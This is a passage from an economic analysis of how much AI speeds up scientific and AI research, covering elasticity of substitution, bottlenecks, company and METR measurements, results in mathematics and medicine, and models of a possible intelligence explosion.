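Jones bases his σ of 0.5 largely on his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. For each of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, they estimated how the impact of a team's work depends on its members. σ was below one in every field, with a median of about 0.5. At that value, a team's impact is a harmonic average of its members' individual impacts. If one member of a two-person team usually produces work that scores 9 and the other produces work that scores 1, their joint work can be expected to score about 1.8, well below the ordinary average of 5.

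However, Ahmadpoor and Jones compared teams with different people, not laboratories with different machines. Co-authors may rely on each other's judgement in a way that a biologist doesn't rely on a gene sequencer. Jones argues, plausibly, that the same principles apply to people and machines, but the study can't confirm this.

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, did look at equipment. They estimated how American patent applications from 1968 to 2019 depended on research capital and research staff, and found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8. If Jones and Tonetti's argument about production also holds for research, this figure is an upper limit on σ. It is still well above 0.5, and the difference has large consequences when machines' share of costs is one-third:

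| σ among research tasks | Speed-up, machines 100 times better at today's tasks | Speed-up, machines infinitely better at today's tasks | Human tasks AI must take over for a tenfold speed-up, with perfect machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 85% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.25 | 53% |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 7.6 | 5% |

The claim that AI must take over half of human research tasks before a tenfold acceleration is possible holds only if σ is about 0.5. If σ is 0.8, perfect machines would need to take over only another 5 per cent of tasks. But a higher σ helps imperfect machines much less. With machines 100 times better than today's, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the speed-up only from a factor of 2.0 to 3.1.

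The evidence from AI companies is even less settled. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies shifted their spending towards it. From this shift, the paper estimates an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would mean that researchers and computing power can easily replace each other.

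But perhaps researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models, and those models have grown so fast that each experiment has become more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu count experiments instead of computing power, the estimate falls to about zero, which means that extra researchers don't help without extra experiments. I would not put much weight on either estimate, because both rest on 27 observations and on the assumption that every company's research computing was always one-third of its training computing. Whitfill and Wu had that ratio for only one company in one year.

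Jones also appeals to Amdahl's law, which calculates how much a computer program speeds up when one component gets faster. If a step that takes a third of the running time becomes instant, the program runs 1.5 times as fast. Jones treats this as a case of σ = 0.5 because the law takes a harmonic average of the components' speeds. In his model of a laboratory, however, σ = 0.5 gives 2.25, and only a σ near zero gives 1.5. The results differ because a laboratory can do more of an automated task to make up for doing less of the others, while a program has to complete every step. Research that follows a fixed sequence of steps may therefore gain less than his main example suggests.

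Most growth models that include AI set σ between 0.5 and 0.67, according to Tadepalli, who uses 0.61 but allows anything from 0 to 0.83. The values in those models mostly come from estimates for the whole economy. For research, 0.5 is a reasonable starting point, but the evidence does not justify treating any threshold based on it as precise.

### What computers did for discovery

Jones's most intuitive argument for a low σ comes from tools researchers already have. A computer can run a regression on a million observations in seconds, and he estimates that doing it by hand would take him a lifetime. Data analysis is a large part of what economists do, yet he sees no sign that economics now advances ten times as fast as before statistical software. Telescopes and microscopes improved human sight almost without limit, but astronomers still don't know what dark matter is, and many diseases still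 have no cure.

Suppose calculation once accounted for a third of the cost of research in some field and then became 100 billion times cheaper. If σ were one, progress in that field would now be more than 4,000 times as fast. Nobody has seen such a large speedup, so σ must be below one in fields where calculation made up that much of the cost.

In other fields the argument is weaker. If calculation made up only 5 per cent of research costs, the same improvement would make progress about 3.5 times as fast at σ = 1, and growing difficulty could easily have offset a gain of that size. If computers made researchers more productive, ideas must have become harder to find even faster than the 20-fold rise in American research effort since 1930 implies. Progress could therefore have stayed steady even if computers helped a great deal. Jones also admits that it is hard to know how to measure the rate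 of progress in a field like economics.

New tools can also create work for people. In a discussion of Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall notes that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the research. A better detector produces more data, and people have to decide what to look for in it.

### Research that needs experiments

The research tasks that AI can't do on a computer are often physical. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) asks what would limit science if machines did nearly all computer-based research better and more cheaply than people. Particle accelerators have limited hours, telescopes have observing schedules, and specimens need preparation. However long an AI system reasons about existing measurements, it can't supply one that nobody has made.

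How much AI speeds up research by doing only some of the tasks depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, between cognitive and physical work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes a σ of one, with cognitive work making up 70 per cent of research inputs. If AI multiplied cognitive work by 1,000 while laboratories and equipment stayed the same, research effort would rise about 126-fold. With a σ of 0.5, it would rise only 3.3-fold. The 70 per cent is labour's share of American research spending, which includes the wages of people who run experiments by hand, so the true cognitive share is probably lower.

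Mathematics and parts of computer science largely avoid the problem because a computer can both propose an answer and check it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore expects theoretical fields to speed up first, with other fields following as they find quicker ways to test ideas. But bottlenecks can appear even in mathematics. OpenAI gave an AI model about 4,000 open problems and, in October 2026, released 722 manuscripts it had produced. DeBardeleben argues that the slow part is now formal checking, independent review and fitting the results into existing mathematics. AI research also takes place on computers, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that AI companies use much of their computing power for experiments, so a shortage could hold them back.

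Better reasoning can replace some experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that researchers can design experiments more carefully, choose the most promising ones and try ideas at a small scale first. Suppose a chemist normally tests 100 compounds to find one that works, and AI can rule out half of them beforehand. Each test still takes as long, but a discovery needs half as many. In the example with unlimited thinking and fixed laboratories, that would double the ceiling from 3.3 to 6.7. Jones's calculations leave this out because they hold the productivity of the remaining human tasks constant.

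Simulation can help in the same way, as DeBardeleben accepts, but only where researchers have already compared the simulation with real measurements. In a new field, they may need many experiments before they can trust a simulation. Choosing experiments is also hard to automate. DeBardeleben cites a test in which AI systems ranked scientific hypotheses, and even the best method was far from reliable.

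Machines can take over some of the physical work too. In a closed-loop laboratory, an AI system proposes an experiment, robotic instruments run it, and the AI uses the result to choose the next one. DeBardeleben expects these laboratories to work best with standard samples and procedures, such as those in much of chemistry. They would help less with field expeditions, very large facilities or one-time events.

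Over several decades, researchers might also reorganise their methods around the tasks AI can automate. Universities and laboratories plan their work around a shortage of expert time, so estimates of σ from their past behaviour may be too low once expertise is abundant. A field might switch to questions that simulations can answer, or build many small automated instruments instead of a large one that needs a team of specialists. Nobody has measured σ in research over decades. Particle physicists, however, have had decades to adapt to cheap computing and still do much of the work themselves.

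## How much AI has sped up research so far

Studies of AI's effect on research measure different things. Some measure the share of research tasks that AI does, or the time it saves on one task. Others count papers or designs. A few measure finished results, such as a proof, a better AI model or an approved drug. Because of bottlenecks, AI can greatly speed up the early steps of research while barely speeding up finished results.

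### What AI does inside AI companies

AI companies publish more figures than anyone else, mostly about their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the tasks that its researchers hand to agents, AI programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 agents completed, without human intervention, 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

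The type of work matters at least as much as its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

OpenAI's September post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), divides AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Agents were doing more work in every phase than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of what they produced. They were good at troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because so few people came. Agents still needed help on longer tasks, and people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours.

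In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

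### The automated share and the machine cost share

Jones's model of research depends on the machines' share of tasks and their share of spending. The companies' figures narrow down these two numbers only a little.

OpenAI's 46 per cent is the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed among those researchers chose to delegate. If researchers delegated half of all such tasks, agents completed 23 per cent of the total, and if they delegated a fifth, only 9 per cent. The success rate can also rise because researchers learn what agents are good at and choose better tasks to delegate. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, and The Rundown AI notes that this could explain part of the improvement. In the September analysis, OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, which probably left out much of the open-ended work, where success is hard to judge.

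Anthropic's 26 per cent figure avoids some of these problems, but a task that Claude leads still takes some of a person's time. If supervising takes a quarter as long as doing the task by hand, the 26 per cent frees about 20 per cent of human working time.

In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. If a researcher costs the company $1 million a year, or about $4,000 per working day, agents would account for 38 per cent of the combined cost of researchers and agents, up from about 13 per cent in mid-August, when the median was a little over $600. The true figure could be lower, because running the models costs OpenAI less than it charges, or higher, because the heaviest users use up to $23,000 a day. The calculation also leaves out the computing power used for experiments, which belongs in the machines' share.

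Most of the models assume that laboratories have already found the best mix of people and machines. A machine cost share that triples in two months fits that assumption poorly, and OpenAI's researchers are clearly still working out what to use agents for.

### Time saved on a task

The most careful evidence on whether AI saves time comes from a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. They took 19 per cent longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

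The tools have become much better since then. In new data that METR (2026) reported in February, programmers who had returned from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, although the margin of error ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The experiment had become less reliable by then, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. The true saving was therefore probably larger.

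Companies have therefore turned to surveys. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would trade for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that answer implies that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. But the programmers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI was helping them. In May, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey at Anthropic provided little evidence about risk, citing this problem, small samples and the way the questions were framed.

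When researchers work faster, AI progress speeds up by less, because experiments still need computing power. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. It reads a statement by Anthropic as implying that they would have to work about 40 times as fast. If the rate of progress is proportional to a fixed power of researchers' speed, researchers who work 1.7 times as fast would make progress about 26 per cent faster on Redwood's guess and about 10 per cent faster on the figure it draws from Anthropic's statement.

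METR also measures how long a task AI can handle. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months. The estimated rate depends on which tasks the testers choose. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. These tests cover well-defined work, mostly software, and don't measure what share of a research project consists of such work.

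### Are AI models improving faster?

The finished result of an AI company's research is a better model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most serious attempt so far to find out whether better models are arriving faster. A small METR team had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

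The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the figures:

| How METR measured the pace | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Main estimate, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
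| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. That would make AI responsible for a 1.7-fold speed-up on the main estimate and a 1.3-fold one when all developers are included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

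Progress also sped up in 2024, when AI did very little AI research. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a similar index, found that progress became about 90 per cent faster in April of that year, around the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A near-doubling of the pace can therefore come from a new training method, and METR itself thinks other causes probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

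Outsiders can't check METR's attribution because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic's own account is similar but more cautious. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast, while *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

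Twice as many index points a year may not mean twice as much progress, because nobody knows whether a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down. Even so, a speed-up of 1.3 to 2 times is the most plausible reading of the evidence, and it is much smaller than the growth in AI use. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025.

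### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

Finished results have sped up most clearly in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where research doesn't have to wait for a laboratory.

In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had used for decades to argue that other problems were hard. One was that the number of steps needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero must grow roughly with the square of the list's length. The new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it.

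A larger surprise came the same month, when OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis was that any method for solving 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle, must take exponentially longer as the puzzle grows. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that one of its models had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, ten days before OpenAI's release on 26 October. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since models from two companies solved the same problem within weeks. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, was found with AI and released in November.

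A record that mathematicians have chased for years measures the pace of research better than famous problems do, because each famous problem is different and people remember only the successes. One such record is for the rank of an elliptic curve, which measures how many independent rational solutions the curve's equation has. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record took 18 years to rise by one, to 29. AI-assisted searches then raised it by three, to at least 32, between August and November 2026 (Quanta Magazine, *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, 2026). But the searches used a technique that Elkies had pioneered, so AI sped up the use of a human idea.

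The pace of autumn 2026 may not last. Mathematicians had accumulated many open problems over the decades, and AI has just made its first serious attempt at them. If the models stopped improving, a second attempt at the 4,000 or so problems that OpenAI gave its model would presumably yield much less, and the burst of results would be a one-time gain, or level effect.

People also still have to find errors. A day after releasing its 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. Together, these were only about 2 per cent of the total.

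A finished proof can also have little immediate use. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, before counting any overhead in the new method. The result is valuable for what computer scientists can learn from it about which problems are hard.

### Papers and topics

Papers are the easiest research output to count across science as a whole. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. These are correlations, and productive scientists in well-funded groups may be more likely to adopt new tools. Most of the period studied also predates language models.

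*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring an effect because it followed the same authors over time. The researchers inferred from signs in the text when each author began writing with a language model. After that point, authors' output rose by about a third on a preprint site used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, and by more than half on sites for biology and social science. But much of this increase may come from faster writing rather than faster research. Among papers written with a model's help, those with more complex prose were less likely to be published, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

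How scientists use AI fits this explanation. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. The academics followed up on about a third of requests to ask for corrections, checks or clarification. Of those who answered a survey, 98 per cent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had chosen to sign up for the plan, and their answers don't measure any actual speed-up.

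Scientists can also publish more papers while covering fewer topics. The narrowing of topics that Bazzichi and colleagues cite comes from Hao and colleagues' study, which also found that scientists engaged 22 per cent less with one another's work. AI seems to draw them towards subjects that already have plenty of data. If so, research output has grown less than the number of papers has, since several groups may be finding much the same thing.

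### Proteins, materials and medicines

In the laboratory sciences, AI has been most successful at producing candidates for testing. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models could design proteins that bind to chosen targets, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and select candidates. About 11 per cent of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests. Specialised software could already do this well. In 2023 the biochemist David Baker's group reported a success rate of 19 per cent with a program called RFdiffusion, although the targets and tests differed. The 2026 result was an advance because a general model did work that used to require a specialised one. A protein that binds its target still has to pass further tests before it can become a medicine.

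Materials science has a similar gap between candidates and products. In 2023 Google DeepMind predicted 380,000 stable crystals that might be worth making, far more than chemists could try. That year researchers in Berkeley reported that an automated laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, but other chemists re-examined the data and argued that none of them was new. A widely cited 2024 working paper claimed large gains from AI in an industrial materials laboratory, but MIT disavowed it in 2025.

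Medicine has the best records of what happens after discovery, because regulators require a fixed series of trials. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III compares it with existing treatment in many patients. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counts the results up to the end of 2023.

| | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Success rate | Usual success rate |
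|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 | 88% | 40–65% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 | 40% | About 30–40% |

AI seems to be good at designing molecules that are safe and behave well in the body. There is no evidence yet that it is better at choosing molecules that cure people, which depends on understanding the disease. The count includes only ten drugs in Phase II, so the true success rate there could be anywhere from about 17 to 69 per cent. The count is three years old, and many of the companies chose well-understood targets, which would inflate the results.

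In an industry study of trials from 2011 to 2020, 52 per cent of drugs passed Phase I and 7.9 per cent were eventually approved. If the Phase I advantage is real and nothing else changes, a Phase I pass rate of 88 per cent would raise the approval rate to about 13 per cent, and the same number of candidates would yield about two-thirds more medicines.

They would take just as long to arrive. In the same study, successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from the start of Phase I to approval, including 1.3 years with the regulator. If the work before trials takes five years and AI makes it instantaneous, the total falls from 15.5 years to 10.5. At the average pace, a drug that AI helped to discover in 2024 would reach patients in the mid-2030s.

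Individual cases suggest that early drug development has become faster. Insilico Medicine says it took about 18 months to go from choosing a target to a drug candidate for a fatal lung disease, a stage that usually takes several years. In a 2025 trial of the drug with 71 patients, lung capacity rose slightly in those on the highest dose and fell in those on a placebo. The result was promising, but the trial lasted only 12 weeks and was too small to establish that the drug works.

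### How to tell faster results from faster steps

| Field | What has become faster | Are finished results arriving faster? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Finding and writing proofs | Yes |
| AI research | Coding, monitoring and troubleshooting | Probably, at least on well-specified tasks |
| Protein design | Finding proteins that bind to a target | Yes for binding, not shown for medicines |
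| Materials | Predicting compounds | Not shown |
| Medicine | Finding drug candidates | Not shown |
| Science as a whole | Writing papers | Not shown |

AI may have had effects that haven't been shown yet. A drug whose development AI sped up in 2025 can't be in the approval figures yet, and a paper's importance often takes a decade to become clear.

A better study would choose an endpoint in advance, such as a compound that a second laboratory has made or a drug that has passed Phase II. It would then compare how long teams with and without AI take to reach it and how much they spend, including the cost of computing and of the time people spend checking. Researchers would have to assign AI to whole teams rather than single tasks, because time saved on one task may only mean a longer wait for the next. METR's experience suggests that few teams would agree to work without AI, but they might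 accept different limits on how much they can use.

AI companies could provide a simpler test by reporting each year how much computing power they need to train a model to a fixed standard, and how many people and how much experimental computing went into the improvement. METR saw estimates of this kind of progress at Anthropic, but the company removed them along with other evidence.

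## When AI speeds up the research that improves AI

In most fields, research leads to more research only indirectly. A new idea raises output, and some of the extra output goes toward equipment or staff for the next project. In AI research, the effect can be much more direct. If a programmer finds a way to run a model with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies. If those copies do AI research, the research workforce doubles without any new spending.

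In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", which he expected to end in an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. They use the term for anything from AI that helps people write code to AI that designs its successor alone, so the term doesn't necessarily mean that progress speeds up.

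*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million automated researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies now employ thousands of people. The estimate divides the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI can generate each day by the roughly 500,000 that AI models use on research tasks that would take a person a working day. It assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

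### Software research on a fixed number of chips

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software and the number of chips never changes. Research effort, E, is then proportional to the efficiency of the software, A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth of A = c × A^(−β) × A^λ = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above one and growth rises as the software improves. If r is below one, the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

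The same formula gives the speed of an explosion. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency raises its growth rate by 31 per cent, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. Better software currently doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If progress started at that pace, it would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. This estimate leaves out any sudden jump when the automated researchers first arrive.

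A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means doubling the number of researchers working at the same time would more than double their output. With λ at 1 and the same r, the wait is 23 months. The next table keeps λ at 1 and the first doubling at about 4.5 months.

| r for software | Time each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software needed by then |
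|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 15% longer | Never | – |
| 1 | The same | Never | – |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 7.6 years | 2 quadrillion-fold |
| 1.26 | 13% shorter | 2.5 years | 70,000-fold |
| 1.89 | 28% shorter | 1.2 years | 130-fold |

With an r only slightly above one, progress would therefore accelerate, but not enough to be an explosion in practice. If r were 1.07, software would have to become about two quadrillion times as efficient before progress was ten times as fast, and it would surely hit some limit long before that.

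The size of λ matters too. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), a simulation model of AI automation, uses an r of 1.25 for software but a λ of only 0.4. With those values the wait is more than six years, and software would have to improve 3 trillion-fold. Raising λ to 1 while keeping the same r cuts the wait to about two and a half years and the required improvement to 100,000-fold.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

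In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for several kinds of software from the history of research effort and efficiency gains. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made new estimates for AI in 2025, which both Tadepalli and Chan and colleagues report. Tadepalli made a separate estimate in October 2026, based mainly on the falling cost of running language models.

| Kind of software | Estimate by | r | Uncertainty range |
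|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 1.1 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 1.4 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 3.5 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
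| Language models, mainly running costs | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above one, but five of the seven ranges include values both above and below one. Chess has the best data and the lowest estimate. Even for chess, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho say the evidence that research effort caused the progress is weak, and they warn that simply dividing one growth rate by the other probably overstates the returns.

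Tadepalli's figure depends heavily on a few rough numbers. Each year, AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient, while research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two growth factors is 1.07. One of the four efficiency estimates behind the 2.5 puts growth at about a tenth of the others. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

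The estimates could be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by counting the people who published papers in each field, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas the field borrowed. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out that better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run, which should raise r. They cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, after adjusting for this and for limited computing power. They think it about 50 per cent likely that software research could sustain an acceleration by itself, which is reasonable given how inconclusive the data are.

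### Adding chips, other research and production

Better chips can also run more automated researchers, and a richer economy can afford more chips. Davidson and colleagues combine these feedback loops in their 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Their model covers software research, chip research, general research, and production. AI can automate a different share of the tasks in each.

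To see where their condition for explosive growth comes from, suppose that σ is one and that AI labour, the amount of work that AI running on the world's chips can do, rises by 1 per cent.

If AI does a share f of the tasks in software research, effort there rises by f per cent, and software eventually improves by f × r per cent. Chip research works the same way. General research raises the economy's productivity and so its output, while AI labour used in production raises output directly. The extra output pays for more chips. Better software, better chips and more chips all add to AI labour, and the total feedback is

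1 × f(software) + 5 × f(chips) + 0.53 × f(general research) + 1 × f(production)

The first three weights are the values of r for each kind of research. Production has a weight of one because 1 per cent more output pays for 1 per cent more chips. If the total is above one, a 1 per cent increase in AI labour leads to a further increase of more than 1 per cent, and growth is explosive. If AI did 10 per cent of the tasks in all four sectors, the total would be 0.75. Each improvement would eventually grow to about four times its original size, but growth would not keep accelerating.

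Setting the total equal to one gives the share of tasks that AI would have to do:

| Where AI automates tasks | Threshold with r = 5 for chips | Threshold with r = 3 for chips |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors | 13% | 18% |
| Software and chip research only | 17% | 25% |
| Chip research only | 20% | 33% |
| Software research only | 100% | 100% |

These numbers are surprisingly low, given that Claude already led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August. But most of the feedback comes from chips, and Anthropic's figure is weak evidence of how much chip research AI can do. "Automated" here also means done by AI that improves along with chips and software, so a tractor or an ordinary assembly line doesn't count.

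The r of 5 for chips is uncertain. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use a similar figure for all the inputs to chip research, including equipment. If human thinking makes up 60 per cent of those inputs, r for thinking alone is about 3, the value in the last column. They then double it, because better chips also allow more capable models to be trained, and lower the result to about 4, because researchers have already found the easiest ideas. Some engineers expect current chip designs to run into physical limits, which would lower r further.

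Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate a roughly 75 per cent chance that software and chip research could together sustain an acceleration. Their estimate rises to 90 per cent if AI and robots also build the chips. They describe their work as a rough research note, and their estimates don't account for regulation or other human decisions to slow progress.

In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues that reaches infinite growth within about six years, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors. Software contributes 1 to the total feedback, which would be a borderline case on its own. The other sectors add 0.33, of which 0.25 comes from chip research, so automating a small share of chip research is enough to make growth explosive.

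The six-year date depends on strong assumptions about starting growth and investment. The simulation starts AI progress at its recent, very fast pace. If all the growth rates started half as high, the same path would take roughly twice as long. The simulation also assumes that higher output keeps financing more computing power, but real companies may take years to build chip factories and power stations, and investors may not want to pay for them. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the feedback could be strong than it is for the six-year date.

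### When people keep some of the research tasks

The thresholds assume that σ is one, so the importance of AI's share of the work doesn't change with the amount of AI labour. With σ below one, cost disease makes research depend more and more on the tasks that people still do.

Let b be the share of research tasks that AI does, X the amount of AI labour and L the amount of human labour. The constant-elasticity formula implies

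AI's cost share / people's cost share = (b/(1−b))^(1/σ) × (X/L)^(−(1−σ)/σ)

As X/L grows, the last term shrinks, so AI's cost share falls unless b/(1−b) rises fast enough to compensate. This requires the ratio of human to automated tasks, (1−b)/b, to fall at least (1−σ) times as fast as X/L grows.

Suppose AI labour doubles every year relative to human labour and σ is 0.5. The ratio of human to automated tasks must then fall by 29 per cent a year (a factor of 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71). If AI starts with half the tasks, the share left to people must fall to 15 per cent after five years and 3 per cent after ten.

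| σ | Required yearly fall, AI labour doubling each year | Required yearly fall, AI labour growing tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 38% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 68% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 21% |

During an explosion, AI labour would grow faster and faster, so automation would have to speed up too. Davidson and colleagues therefore conclude that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

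Tadepalli estimates whether automation is fast enough for an explosion, using METR's measurements of the length of task AI can complete. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of that length automates about 60 per cent of the work people still do. Between 2023 and 2025 the length doubled every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. Software progress alone would then cut the human share of tasks by about 69 per cent a year. At the recent growth rate of research effort, and with σ at 0.61, an explosion requires a fall of only about 28 per cent a year.

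That margin is large, but it depends on METR's tasks being representative, and a task counts as automated once AI succeeds at it half the time. Deciding which line of research to pursue may not become automatable just because AI can write longer programs. Tadepalli's uncertainty range also includes cases in which automation is too slow.

Efficiency also has to improve as tasks are automated, because on a fixed number of chips each newly automated task takes computing power from the others. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, automation was fast enough in 85 per cent of cases, efficiency in 56 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges come from noisy historical data.

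If AI can never do some essential tasks, the explosion eventually fails, however far r is above one. With σ at 0.5 and 5 per cent of research tasks permanently human, even unlimited AI labour could raise research effort to at most 400 times what the human researchers could achieve alone. With r at one, software would end up about 400 times as efficient as on its old path, a huge gain that still does not permanently raise its growth rate.

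### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need to train models to test their ideas, so extra researchers may have to wait for computing power. Whitfill and Wu examine whether AI software could still improve explosively if the number of chips stayed fixed. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour, human or automated, and computing power for experiments.

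| Elasticity between researchers and computing power | Condition for a software explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r above 1 divided by labour's share of research costs |
| Below 1 | Ideas must get easier to find as software improves |

If labour accounts for half of research costs, the middle condition requires an r above 2, which is higher than any of the estimates for AI. The last condition is stricter still. It requires a negative β, which would make progress accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

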